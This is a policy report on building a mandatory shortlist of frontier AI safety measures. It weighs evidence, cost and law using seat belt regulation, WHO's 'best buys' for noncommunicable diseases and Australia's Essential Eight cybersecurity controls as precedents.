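# A Mandatory Shortlist of Frontier AI Safety Measures: Evidence, Cost and Law

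## What is a shortlist of safety measures, and why want one for frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies ("developers"), including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train these models. Governments and many developers worry that people will use the models for cyberattacks or bioterrorism, or that operators will lose control of a model.

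A safety measure is anything a developer does, voluntarily or because the law requires it, to lower the chance or the size of such harm. Measures can be technical, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, or organisational, such as a channel through which staff can report concerns without losing their jobs. A shortlist is a small set of measures chosen from a longer list by stated criteria. The World Health Organization publishes one for public health, called "best buys". For frontier AI, experts have ranked measures by opinion, but no published list scores them on both measured effect and cost.

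The first thing to ask about a measure is how effective it is, meaning how much it reduces harm in use. This can differ a good deal from how well it scores in a test. Cost is the money and time the measure takes, plus any benefits lost because of it. Feasibility is whether anyone can carry it out, which depends on whether the method exists (technical), whether an agency can check it (administrative) and whether people will tolerate it (political).

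### What seat belts show

Seat belts do well on some of these criteria and badly on others, depending on where and how a government requires them. According to David Kidd's *Seat belts*, an overview from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, belts cut the risk of death by 45% for people in the front of a car. The United States required belts in all new cars from January 1968, but most drivers didn't wear them. The Transportation Research Board, which advises the US government on transport, cites a survey of cars from the 1968 to 1971 model years in which 9 to 16% of drivers wore only the lap belt and at most 6% wore both lap and shoulder belts.

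The arithmetic is simple. If one driver in ten wears a belt that cuts the wearer's risk by 45%, the belt prevents 4 or 5% of deaths. In 2025 the rate of belt use was 91.3%, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. At that rate the same belt prevents about 41%. (The sum assumes that wearers and non-wearers run the same risk of a crash. Non-wearers in fact crash more often, so the true figure is somewhat lower.)

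To raise seat belt use, NHTSA required every new car without automatic protection to have an ignition interlock from August 1973. The device kept the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. The National Academies report that belt use reached 60% or more in some 1974 models, compared with about 28% in some 1973 models that only had a buzzer. The interlock worked, but drivers complained and learned to disconnect it, and in 1974 Congress repealed the requirement and forbade NHTSA to issue another. State laws requiring people to buckle up, starting with New York's in 1984, met less resistance, and observed use rose from 14% that year to 62% in 1992.

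NHTSA refused to require the same belt on school buses because of its cost. In 2010 the Center for Auto Safety and 21 co-signatories had petitioned for lap and shoulder belts on every school bus. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Denial of Petition for Rulemaking; School Buses* (2011) estimates that belts on large buses would save about two lives a year, even if every child wore one correctly on every trip, at $23 million to $36 million per life. In 2005 NHTSA had estimated about $544,000 per life for car safety technologies as a group. The two estimates use different methods, but that doesn't explain a gap of forty times or more.

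Seat belts would prevent few deaths on large school buses because the buses are heavy and their strong, padded, closely spaced seats already protect children. A measure's marginal effect is the harm it removes beyond what existing measures already remove, and for these belts it was tiny. NHTSA also feared that making buses more expensive would lead to fewer buses. It estimated that 10 to 19 more children a year could die because they switched to riskier ways of getting to school, several times the number that belts would save.

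A set of safety measures can be worthwhile overall and still include a poor one like this. NHTSA estimates that all US vehicle safety standards together cost over $1 trillion between 1968 and 2019 and brought benefits worth $17.3 trillion. A school-bus rule could have been added without noticeably changing those totals, so each item on a shortlist needs to be justified separately.

### 831 measures from 13 documents

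Nobody has figures of this kind for frontier AI, and there are many candidate measures. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. The team, mostly at MIT and the University of Queensland, counted any "action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk" as a measure.

The researchers started from documents they already knew, followed up the references and searched for work by prominent authors and organisations. They kept documents that proposed a framework or some other structured list. The 13 documents they kept include guidance from the US and UK governments, a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a California bill, a survey of experts and the *International AI Safety Report*. The team tried using language models to extract the measures, but the models missed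 some, merged others and made a few up, so people did the final extraction. They grouped the measures from four documents by theme, then did three rounds of testing the grouping on a new document and revising it. This produced four categories and 23 subcategories.

| Category | Measures | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | testing and auditing, monitoring after release, release in stages |
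| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | risk management, board oversight, whistleblower protection |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | incident reporting, disclosure of risks, access for outside researchers |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | protection of models against theft, limits on model behaviour |
| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | "safety culture", "avoiding hype" |

The 831 entries must contain far fewer distinct measures, though probably still hundreds if those that differ only in detail are counted separately. The counts for the 13 documents add up to 831, which suggests that a practice recommended in five documents is counted five times. Incident reporting alone accounts for 30 entries from 11 documents. Two government documents, one American and one British, supply 373 of the entries, or 45%. The two texts closest to law supply far fewer, with 10 from the California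 bill and 16 from the EU draft.

The database is a reasonable starting point for a shortlist, but it cannot be used to work out marginal effects, because Saeri and colleagues did not assess the measures' effectiveness, cost or interactions. Four of the 13 documents do not link their measures to particular risks. This makes effectiveness hard to define, since a measure against theft of a model does not stop the model from misleading its users.

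Counting how often each measure comes up does not rank them by importance either. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier account of the same work, warns against reading frequency as importance. Its example is alignment, the work of making models follow human values and intentions. The team considers alignment fundamental to preventing catastrophe, but it accounts for only 9 of the 831 entries.

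A catalogue of actions also favours what an outsider can observe, as the researchers concede. "Safety culture" was left over because nobody could turn it into a discrete step, yet it may determine whether the other steps work. A shortlist would have the same problem, probably to a greater degree, because inspectors must be able to check any item that is to be enforced.

### Who chooses now

With hundreds of options and no ranking, the choice falls to whoever has the staff and information to make it. That is still mostly the developers, although some governments have begun to impose duties. Many developers publish a safety framework, a document that explains how the company assesses severe risks and what it does when they rise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of 12 companies. All 12 cover accountability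 and how the company will update the document. Only nine cover how often the company will evaluate its models; those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA do not. A company that writes its own framework can leave out a commitment like this without breaking any promise.

Regulators are badly placed to fill the gap, at least by their own and their advisers' account. The subject came up repeatedly at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. According to the UN's automatic transcript of the session on safe AI, *Thematic discussion 3*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that states with little capacity may have to adopt dominant frameworks that do not fit them or risk being shut out of trade and investment. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science and technology minister, said that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.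 eTrade for all quotes Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research studio in Goa, calling the lack of oversight capacity one of the "least-discussed AI divides". These are informed opinions, and a count of qualified inspectors would be better evidence. Still, an agency with ten specialists might be able to check whether a dozen companies have each taken six measures, but not whether they have each taken hundreds.

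A short common list would also let outsiders compare companies, which is difficult while each company defines its own terms. The danger is that developers might do what is on the list and drop other safety measures. The seriousness of this danger depends on what they would have done without the list and whether the list includes the most important measures.

### The UN co-leads' call for a common baseline

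Bogantes Zamora co-led the Geneva session with Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society. *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), their article published in *Fortune* on 21 September, calls on the UN to develop a "common reference baseline for safety". They want it to rest on international human rights law and draw on existing frameworks and standards: the OECD's AI principles, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, the commitments developers made at the Seoul summit in 2024, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and the technical standards of ISO, the international standards body, and NIST, its US counterpart. Each country could then see the current regulatory minimum and decide what to add.

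The baseline is one of three steps that Finlay and Bogantes Zamora call "no regret" actions, meaning steps with no downside. The other two are a formal channel from the UN's scientific panel on AI into the dialogue, and money and joint regulatory trials so that poorer countries can take part. All three are addressed to the UN. Separately, they want developers to have new systems independently tested against agreed thresholds before release, publish safety protocols, and monitor and report incidents after release. They do not describe these three measures as free of downside, and a test that can delay a release does have one. They also do not estimate how much harm these measures would prevent.

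Two speakers at the United Nations session suggest that building from existing frameworks is harder than it sounds. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, compared the Hiroshima framework with that of the Southeast Asian countries and found far more agreement than gaps. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, tried to match rules one by one and got stuck. He said that "transparency" under an ISO standard requires a model whose workings someone can explain, while under the EU's AI Act it requires logs and other evidence. Both accounts can be right, because the frameworks share aims but differ on what a company must actually do, which a legal duty has to specify.

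The UN has not taken up the idea so far. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas of convergence listed by the dialogue's overall co-chairs: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. A safety baseline is not among them. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) finds no consensus among governments and companies on the risks, the safeguards those risks call for, or who should set the safeguards.

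### Menu, shortlist and baseline

A menu sets out options and leaves the choice to the reader. The UK government used that word for its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), one of the 13 documents in the MIT scan. The document covers nine processes, from model evaluations to audits of training data. The government did not rank them by importance, and it required none of them, so a company cannot violate the document. The government considered companies best placed to judge which processes applied, and it warned that some might turn out to be infeasible or undesirable.

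To make a ranked shortlist, someone applies criteria, rejects most of the options and ranks the rest. The shortlist carries more authority than a menu of options because others can check the judgement behind it. It is still advice that a government or company may ignore.

A legal baseline is the minimum set of measures that every covered developer must implement. It need not come from a ranking, since legislators can write into law whatever they agree on. The "reference baseline" that Finlay and Bogantes Zamora propose would be a document for governments to consult. It would not be a legal baseline, because it would bind no developer until a state passed legislation.

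The school-bus petition was largely an argument about whether seat belts should be in a legal baseline or on a menu of options. Both sides accepted that belts help when a bus rolls over. The petitioners wanted a baseline because thirty years of local choice had put belts on few buses. NHTSA wanted to leave belts on the menu because states and school districts know their own roads and budgets. The dispute also depended on cost and on whether local decision-makers could be trusted to choose well, so evidence on effectiveness could not settle it alone.

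A shortlist for frontier AI likewise raises two separate questions. The first is whether anyone can build one on evidence of effectiveness, cost and feasibility, when most existing rankings rest on opinion. The second is whether governments can then make it binding on the few companies it concerns and keep it current as the models change.

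## How does the World Health Organization choose its "best buys"?

The World Health Organization (WHO) has promoted a shortlist of measures against noncommunicable diseases, mainly heart disease, cancer, diabetes and chronic lung disease, since 2010. Appendix 3 of its global action plan on these diseases contains a long list of recommended measures, and WHO calls those that gain the most health for the money "best buys". It publishes the method and most of the numbers, so outsiders can see how it chose each measure.

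### Two entry rules

A measure must pass two tests before WHO estimates its value for money, according to the technical annex to WHO's latest update (WHO, 2022). At least one study in a peer-reviewed journal must have found and quantified an effect. The measure must also have a clear link to one of the global targets that governments have set for these diseases, such as a 30% cut in salt intake.

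The rule on evidence requires only one study, and it does not specify how strong the study must be or what kind of country it should come from. It would still exclude any frontier AI measure whose effect on harm nobody has measured, however sensible the measure looks.

The rule on targets ties the list to problems that governments have agreed to tackle. Health Policy Watch's *Wide Support for New WHO 'Best Buys' to Address NCDs* reports that civil society groups criticised the latest list for omitting kidney disease and dementia.

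### Counting healthy years

WHO needs a common unit of health to compare a cancer vaccine with a salt campaign. The usual unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to death or illness. Dying ten years early counts as ten DALYs. Living for ten years with an illness that researchers weight at 0.2, on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death), counts as two. WHO measured DALYs averted in the 2017 edition of its best buys. In the latest edition, it measured healthy life years gained, which is the same quantity expressed as a gain.

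Costs are in international dollars (I$), a hypothetical currency that buys as much in any country as a US dollar buys in the United States. This makes costs comparable across countries with different price levels.

WHO uses a cost model called WHO-CHOICE ("Choosing Interventions that are Cost-Effective"). Analysts start with an imaginary population in which existing health measures have no effect, known as the "null" scenario. They add one measure, assume that it reaches 95% of the people who should get it, and calculate how many healthy years people gain over a century. Then they price the staff, drugs, equipment and enforcement that the measure needs over the same period. They discount costs by 3% a year, so later spending counts for less, but they do not discount health. Finally, they divide the cost by the healthy years gained to get the average cost-effectiveness ratio.

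Starting from nothing lets WHO judge old and new measures by the same standard, which is useful if a country is already spending its money badly. However, the ratio does not show a measure's marginal effect. *Cost-Effectiveness of Population Level and Individual Level Interventions to Combat Non-communicable Disease* (Bertram, Chisholm and colleagues, 2021) presents the analysis behind the 2017 edition. It also reports what each measure adds to the ones before it, starting with the measure that had the lowest ratio and adding the next most cost-effective one each time.

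In eastern Sub-Saharan Africa, the first tobacco measure in this sequence gains about 348,000 healthy years annually at I$0.14 each, while the fifth gains about 3,300 at I$88 each. The fifth does worse partly because the best measures go first and partly because the earlier ones have already prevented some of the disease. The best-buy label depends on a measure's cost-effectiveness ratio against the null scenario, so a government that already has four tobacco measures cannot use the label to judge what a fifth would add.

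WHO-CHOICE also counts only the health system's costs, leaving out a patient's bus fare to the clinic and a tobacco company's lost sales. An AI shortlist could hardly leave out costs to companies, because developers would bear much of the cost.

### A tobacco tax, worked through

The calculation starts with an effect size. WHO's *The economic and health benefits of tobacco taxation* (2020) gives an estimate for most low- and middle-income countries: tripling the excise tax on tobacco would double cigarette prices and cut consumption by about 40%. (WHO sets out the exact inputs to its model in separate briefs, so this figure shows the kind of effect involved, not necessarily the number in the model.)

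The analysts estimate how much disease a drop in smoking prevents, and how many healthy years that adds. For low- and lower-middle-income countries together, WHO estimates that higher tobacco taxes add 2,400 healthy life years annually per million people, or about 21 hours per person. The taxes cost I$0.01 million per million people, or one cent per person.

Dividing I$10,000 by 2,400 gives about I$4 per healthy life year. WHO rounds the cost to the nearest I$10,000, so the true result could be from I$2 to I$6. WHO publishes only a band, "under I$100", because it regards the global estimates as too rough for exact figures. The roughness hardly matters here, because even if the tax cost ten times as much, the ratio would be I$42, still within that band.

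The ratio leaves out tax revenue. If the tax per packet triples and sales fall by 40%, revenue rises by 80%, as long as smokers do not switch to untaxed tobacco. In *Cost-effective interventions to prevent and control NCDs*, a WHO slide presentation, Totanes says that the benefits of health taxes are probably understated for this reason.

A tobacco tax increase also does well in two national models. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of population-based tobacco control strategies*, on Tanzania, puts it at US$5 per DALY averted, the lowest of five measures. *Cost-Effectiveness of Four Tobacco Control Interventions in Mongolia* estimates that it would cut the share of people who smoke by 5.1 percentage points, against 1.6 for media campaigns. Another best buy, smoke-free workplaces and public places, looks less cost-effective in the Tanzanian model, which puts a workplace smoking ban at US$267 per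 DALY averted. WHO's ratio for that best buy in low-income countries is under I$100.

A tax that looks good in a model can also fail because of local conditions. India's cigarette tax did not substantially reduce tobacco use, according to *Prevention of non-communicable disease* (Isaranuwatchai, Teerawattananon and colleagues, 2020), partly because 85% of the country's smokers smoked bidis, a local product that the tax did not cover.

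### The I$100 threshold

WHO calls a measure a best buy if it costs no more than I$100 per healthy life year on average in low- and lower-middle-income countries. These are some of its estimates for that group, per million people per year:

| Measure | Healthy years gained | Cost (I$ million) | I$ per healthy year | Best buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition labels on the front of food packs | 6,470 | 0.01 | under 100 | Yes |
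| Drugs to help smokers quit | 3,062 | 0.53 | 100–500 | No |
| Drugs for high blood pressure | 2,535 | 1.16 | 100–500 | No |
| Tobacco tax | 2,400 | 0.01 | under 100 | Yes |
| Cancer detection and treatment for people with HIV | 131 | under 0.01 | under 100 | Yes |
| Tax on sugary drinks | 11 | under 0.01 | 100–500 | No |
| Specialist stroke units | 1 | 0.14 | over 50,000 | No |

The threshold selects measures for value for money rather than for the amount of health gained. Blood pressure drugs gain about 19 times as many healthy years as cancer care for people with HIV, yet only the cancer care is a best buy. A government that adopted only the best buys would miss some of the largest gains on the long list.

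WHO describes the best buys as the most cost-effective and feasible measures, but it does not test feasibility separately. Notes beside the measures list requirements, such as an agency able to enforce advertising bans or an organised system for mass screening, but these do not affect which measures get the label. The 28 best buys in the latest edition are exactly the 28 measures in the lowest cost band, so no measure in that band was excluded for being unfair or hard to carry out.

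WHO leaves those judgements to governments. WHO's *Tackling NCDs* (2017), the previous edition, warns that cost-effectiveness analysis "should not be used as the sole basis for decision-making". It tells governments to also consider affordability, their capacity to carry out a measure and its effect on health equity. Thailand gave equity a lot of weight when it adopted a form of dialysis that both rural and urban patients could get. Isaranuwatchai and colleagues cite this decision to show that a measure with a poor cost-effectiveness ratio can still be worth buying.

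The I$100 threshold is a convention, and the right level depends on what a country can pay. WHO calculates that 56% of the measures it analysed pass at I$100 in low-income countries, and that 82% would pass at I$1,000. Bertram and colleagues use no threshold. Instead, a country works down the sequence until its budget runs out.

WHO's draft for the 2022 consultation dropped the term "best buys" and put every measure with a cost analysis into one category. The NCD Alliance, a network of civil society groups, argued that policymakers recognised the term and that WHO should identify the measures it considered most cost-effective (NCD Alliance, 2022). It suggested extending the label to measures costing up to I$500, which would have raised the number of best buys from 28 to 42. WHO restored the label but kept the threshold at I$100.

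The Alliance also objected that the ratios understate the benefits. WHO counts a tobacco measure's effect on a fixed set of diseases, although smoking causes others. The Alliance campaigns for action on these diseases and so has an interest in a longer list, but its objection is sound. It matters most for measures just above the cut-off, such as long-term asthma treatment at roughly I$120.

### From 16 best buys to 28

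| | 2017 edition | Update endorsed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Best buys | 16 | 28 |
| Other measures with a cost analysis | 20 | 30 |
| Measures without a cost analysis | 36 | 32 |
| All measures | 72 | 90 |
| Countries in the analysis | 20, some of them rich | 62, none of them rich |

WHO also lists general "enabling actions", such as setting up a national strategy, which bring the totals to 88 and 112.

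A measure can gain or lose the "best buy" label because WHO changed its data, its models or its definition of the measure, so the increase does not mean that researchers discovered 12 good new measures. Quit lines and similar support for smokers were above the cost threshold in 2017 and are now below it. Drug treatment for people at high risk of a heart attack or stroke was a best buy in 2017, but a broadly similar treatment now costs I$500 to I$1,000 per healthy life year, which is above the threshold.

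A measure without a cost analysis may still be cost-effective. WHO had not analysed the promotion of breastfeeding in 2017, but it has since done so, and the measure is now a best buy. WHO says that it has yet to analyse 32 other measures because it lacked a suitable method or the capacity, and that they may well be cost-effective. For palliative care for cancer, WHO has estimated the cost but has no model of the effect on health.

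Measures that are easy to model are therefore more likely to be labelled "best buys". An AI shortlist would have the same bias if it rated measures such as whistleblower protection as poor value just because their effects are hard to calculate.

### Little evidence from poorer countries

WHO aims the best buys mainly at poorer countries, but few of the studies behind them were done there. For *Evaluation of research on interventions aligned to WHO 'Best Buys' for NCDs* (2018), Allen, Pullar and colleagues searched 13 databases for evaluations in the 83 low- and lower-middle-income countries, published between 1990 and February 2015. Of 2,672 records, 36 studies qualified, 26 of them from India, and 74 of the 83 countries had none.

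The studies covered only 11 of the 24 best buys that WHO was promoting at the time. None looked at alcohol, salt, trans fats or tobacco taxes, although 12 of the countries had introduced tobacco taxes.

This seems to conflict with WHO's statement that there is very strong evidence for tobacco taxes and that they work better in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones. Both can be true, because WHO's group includes upper-middle-income countries such as China, which Allen and colleagues left out. Although their search is more than ten years old, it suggests that the ratios for the poorest countries combined local costs and disease rates with effects measured mostly elsewhere. The Indian cigarette tax is an example of how this can go wrong.

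### Quick buys

Politicians may avoid a good measure if its benefits arrive after they leave office. Galea, Ekberg and colleagues (2025) therefore added speed as a criterion in *Quick buys for prevention and control of noncommunicable diseases*. The team, mostly staff of WHO's European office, took 49 measures from the latest edition that cost less than I$20,000 per DALY averted. For each one, they searched the best available review of the evidence for the earliest statistically significant effect on a target set by the UN or a similar body. A measure counted as a "quick buy" if the effect appeared within five years, roughly the length of a European electoral cycle.

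Twenty-five of the 49 qualified. Smoke-free laws had an effect immediately, tobacco taxes after four months and graphic health warnings after 14 months. The measures that worked quickly were not always good value for money. Drugs that help smokers quit worked within six months but cost too much to be a best buy. Media campaigns against smoking are a best buy, but their first effect took up to seven years to appear.

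The results depend heavily on the targets. Vaccination against human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer, counts as having an immediate effect because the target is the share of girls vaccinated, even though the cancers it prevents would have appeared decades later. Breast screening counts as taking more than ten years to have an effect because its target is a fall in deaths. Galea and colleagues acknowledge that the targets are not directly comparable, and that they looked for the earliest possible effect without considering its size. An AI list could have the same problem if its compilers treated the number of models developers had tested as a measure of harm prevented.

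### A menu and a treaty

No government has to adopt a best buy. WHO's member states endorsed the latest update at the World Health Assembly in 2023, but Appendix 3 only lists options, and it expressly leaves taxation to each country. The Assembly's resolution requires WHO to keep updating the list as data become available, according to the World Economic Forum's *WHO issues new list of interventions to tackle non-communicable diseases* (2023). Totanes adds that member states no longer need to endorse each update, so WHO can make changes more often. Governments probably accept this more easily because the list does not bind them.

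Tobacco is different because it has a treaty, the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which binds the countries that have joined it. The convention covers taxes, smoke-free places, packaging and advertising, so it overlaps with most of the tobacco best buys. To help countries meet their obligations under it, WHO promotes six practical measures under the name MPOWER: monitor tobacco use, protect people from smoke, offer help to quit, warn about the dangers, enforce advertising bans and raise taxes.

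Even the treaty has not produced high taxes everywhere. It calls on its parties to use tax and price policies but lets them choose the rate. In 2018 only 38 countries, with 14% of the world's population, had tobacco taxes that WHO considered high enough. WHO blames much of this shortfall on interference by the tobacco industry. The lack of a required rate also makes it easier for a reluctant government to keep taxes low.

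Galea and colleagues call progress on the best buys as a whole disappointing. They cite an estimate that, unless uptake improves, half of all countries will miss the UN target of cutting early deaths from noncommunicable diseases by a third by 2030. Health Policy Watch reported that no country was on track for the 2025 targets when WHO's Executive Board discussed the latest update.

Cost does not seem to be the main obstacle, since WHO estimates that the measures cost less than US$1 per person per year in 76 poorer countries. Galea and colleagues suspect that politicians wrongly expect the benefits to take too long. Isaranuwatchai and colleagues point instead to a shortage of local evidence and to ministries that plan and budget separately, even though many of the measures require several ministries to cooperate.

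Some countries have done much better. Ten in WHO's European region, including Denmark, Estonia and Kazakhstan, met a regional target, a 25% cut in early deaths, ahead of schedule. Galea and colleagues report that these countries had brought in comprehensive policies against several risks at once. Most are also rich and have good hospitals, so the best buys may explain only part of the drop.

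## How have other sectors turned a list of safety measures into a legal duty?

WHO's best buys are optional, but Australian government departments must take eight cybersecurity measures. The country's electronic intelligence agency picked these from a list of 37. US nuclear regulators must require some safety measures whatever they cost, but have to justify the cost of others. US airlines and their regulator scored measures for preventing crashes and mostly adopted the best ones voluntarily.

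### Australia's list of 37

The Australian Signals Directorate (2010), or ASD, has published advice on keeping intruders out of computer networks since February 2010. In the 2017 version, the Australian Signals Directorate rates 37 strategies on effectiveness, likely resistance from users, upfront cost and the cost of upkeep. These are nine of them:

| Strategy | Effectiveness | User resistance | Upfront cost | Upkeep |
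|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application control (only approved programs can run) | Essential | Medium | High | Medium |
| Patching applications (installing security fixes) | Essential | Low | High | High |
| Multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) | Essential | Medium | High | Medium |
| Regular backups | Essential | Low | High | High |
| Built-in operating system defences against common exploits | Excellent | Low | Low | Low |
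| Continuous monitoring of computer logs | Excellent | Low | Very high | Very high |
| Control of USB drives and other connected devices | Very good | High | High | Medium |
| User education | Good | Medium | High | Medium |
| Antivirus software that recognises known malware | Limited | Low | Low | Low |

ASD gives eight strategies its top rating and calls them the Essential Eight. The four not shown above are patching operating systems, restricting administrator privileges, restricting macros (small programs inside Microsoft Office files) and "hardening" applications by switching off risky features.

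ASD chose its eight essential strategies for effectiveness alone. Five of them have a high upfront cost and none has a low one. Five other strategies are rated low on staff resistance, upfront cost and upkeep, but none is among the eight. WHO does almost the opposite, since a cheap measure with a small benefit can be a best buy. ASD's table gives no amounts of money, so nobody can work out value for money from it, but a department can see which measures will strain its budget or annoy its staff.

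ASD based the ratings on its experience of responding to incidents, looking for weaknesses in government systems, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in as an attacker would. The ratings do not come from trials comparing organisations with and without a measure. This evidence is good for showing how an intruder got in and what would have blocked that step. It is less useful for working out what the intruder would have tried next, and it leaves out break-ins that nobody noticed or reported.

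OpenGov Asia reports that ASD estimated that an earlier list, the "Top 4", could counter at least 85% of the techniques used in intrusions. That figure is a share of techniques, not of attacks or damage, so if intruders switch to the remaining techniques, the damage falls by much less than 85%.

A measure's importance also depends on the threat. ASD intends its eight measures mainly to counter outside intruders and ransomware (malware that locks up data until the victim pays). Against employees who steal data, it recommends starting with controls on USB drives and outgoing email, neither of which is among the eight.

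### From four compulsory measures to eight

The Top 4 were application control, patching applications, patching operating systems and restricting administrator privileges. They came from a list of 35 measures and became compulsory for government agencies in April 2013. Agencies had until July 2014 to comply.

The Australian National Audit Office's *Cyber Resilience* reports that none of the seven bodies in the first audit, published in June 2014, complied. In the next round, all four bodies told the auditors that they complied, but iTnews' *AFP falls short of cyber security audit* reports that two of them, the federal police and the industry department, did not.

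ASD expanded the list to eight in February 2017, but the government did not yet make the four additions compulsory. The 2017–18 edition of the Australian National Audit Office's *Cyber Resilience* found that one of three audited bodies complied with the Top 4 and that none had implemented the other four. The sample is small, but a strong recommendation was not enough to get these three bodies to implement the additions.

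In 2021 the Australian National Audit Office examined seven more bodies and found that none had fully implemented the Top 4. Three had reported fully implementing at least one of the four, but two of them were wrong about one measure. One of the two was the Attorney-General's Department, which ran the security policy that made the measures compulsory. Across its audits since 2014, the audit office put compliance at 24%. Similarly, 72% of bodies reported for 2018–19 that they had not fully implemented the policy.

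No agency was verifying these reports. *Best of 2020* (Bushell-Embling, 2020) reported that the audit office had already found "no evidence that the regulatory framework has driven sufficient improvement". In 2021 the audit office recommended stronger arrangements for holding bodies to account. The Attorney-General's Department and ASD agreed to most of the narrower recommendations addressed to them, but only "noted" this one.

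Compliance with four measures was poor, so the government required eight. iTnews' *Cyber basics still beyond fed gov as Essential Eight mandate looms* dates the change to July 2022. The duty covers "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", which are mainly departments and agencies. Government-owned companies and other corporate bodies are encouraged but not required to follow the list.

### How eight measures become 87 requirements

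"Patch applications" is too vague to enforce, because a department could do it once a year. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017) therefore defines four levels according to the attackers that an organisation wants to stop:

- **Level Zero** means that there are weaknesses that even a basic attacker could exploit.
- **Level One** is meant to stop attackers who use widely available tools and will take any victim.
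- **Level Two** is meant to stop attackers who spend more time on a target, for example by tricking staff into giving away login codes.
- **Level Three** is meant to stop attackers who adapt to a particular target and rely much less on public tools.

Government bodies must reach Level Two on all eight strategies. At that level, they must install a fix for an online service within 48 hours if the vendor calls the flaw critical or a working attack exists. They must also use multi-factor authentication that resists phishing (fake messages and websites that trick people into revealing their login details). The Australian Signals Directorate's list of controls contains 46 separate requirements at Level One and 87 at Level Two, counting those that appear under several strategies only once. An inspector therefore has to check 87 requirements to confirm that a body has reached Level Two on all eight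 strategies.

An organisation's overall maturity level under the Essential Eight is that of its weakest strategy. It can substitute another safeguard if it shows that the protection is equivalent. But an organisation that skips a whole strategy and accepts the risk, or buys insurance against it, scores zero overall, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model FAQ*. A department therefore cannot comply just by having a manager sign off on the risk.

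ASD revises the levels as attackers' methods change, after consulting government and industry. In November 2023, it tightened the rules on patching times and multi-factor authentication, among other things. It also moved some requirements from Level Three to Level Two, including a list of applications that organisations must block.

### Compliance since 2022

The Australian Signals Directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) gives the share of government bodies at Level Two or higher:

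| Strategy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting Office macros | 64% | 68% | 81% |
| Regular backups | 70% | 59% | 67% |
| Patching operating systems | 46% | 51% | 62% |
| Patching applications | 44% | 45% | 56% |
| Hardening user applications | 48% | 37% | 49% |
| Application control | 57% | 36% | 48% |
| Restricting administrator privileges | 40% | 31% | 46% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 54% | 23% | 34% |
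| **All eight** | **25%** | **15%** | **22%** |

Three years after the duty began, 22% of the 180 bodies that responded to the survey, or about 40, met its requirements in full by reaching Level Two. The duty covered 101 of the 180, so the rate among those could be higher. But even if all 40 were among the 101, roughly 60% of the bodies with a duty would have been in breach of it.

Ratings fell in 2024 mostly because the requirements changed. Until November 2023, a department could count a security question as a second proof of identity. Departments that had relied on this then received lower ratings, even though their systems were as secure as before. ASD could have avoided the confusion by publishing results against both the old and new requirements for a year.

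Compliance is also concentrated in the same bodies. Multi-factor authentication was the hardest measure, and 34% of bodies met it, while 22% met all eight. About two thirds of the bodies that met the hardest measure therefore met every measure. This suggests that the problem lies more in some bodies' capacity than in any single measure. Old technology is part of the problem, and 59% said it had hindered their work on the eight measures. The most common reasons they gave for keeping it were a lack of dedicated funding and of workable replacements.

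The result depends heavily on who defines success. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Progress ongoing to improve the Australian Government's cyber resilience*, 92% of bodies achieved "Effective" compliance in the government's separate assessment of its whole security policy, and 79% did so for technology security. The 92% and 22% figures are both accurate, but they come from different assessments.

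These percentages are largely self-reported by the bodies. ASD carried out only seven in-depth maturity assessments in 2024–25, but it also scans the bodies' internet-facing systems from outside every quarter and sends each body its results. Among other things, it looks for protection against forged email, which 5% of government domains had in 2018 and 85% had in May 2025. The regular scans may have helped, but a few bodies with many domains account for much of the latest rise, and this protection is far easier to set up than application control.

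It is also unclear how much harm the duty has prevented. ASD responded to 406 incidents reported by government bodies in 2023–24 and 408 in 2024–25. These totals depend on how many incidents the bodies notice and report, and only 35% of bodies said they reported at least half. A comparison of break-ins at bodies above and below Level Two would be more useful, but ASD's report does not include one.

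### Why Australia is replacing the list

ASD launched a successor to the Essential Eight, the ASD Essentials, on 15 October 2026. In iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*, ASD official Chris Horlyck said that the old list predated widespread cloud computing and did not suit it well. He also accepted a long-standing complaint that tougher requirements made organisations seem to go backwards.

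ASD's replacement for the Essential Eight sets outcomes and lets organisations choose how to achieve them. iTnews' *ASD’s Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder* reports that the new framework replaces the single overall maturity level with separate ratings for areas such as identity services, backed by evidence such as independent tests.

This should go out of date more slowly than a rule about Microsoft Office macros, but it will probably be harder to enforce. An assessor can check whether a department installed a fix within 48 hours, but judging whether its identity services are secure enough takes more skill, and two assessors may disagree. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) reports that just over 400 assessors are registered under the government's scheme, and quotes the head of the Australian Computer Society warning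 that skilled people are scarce.

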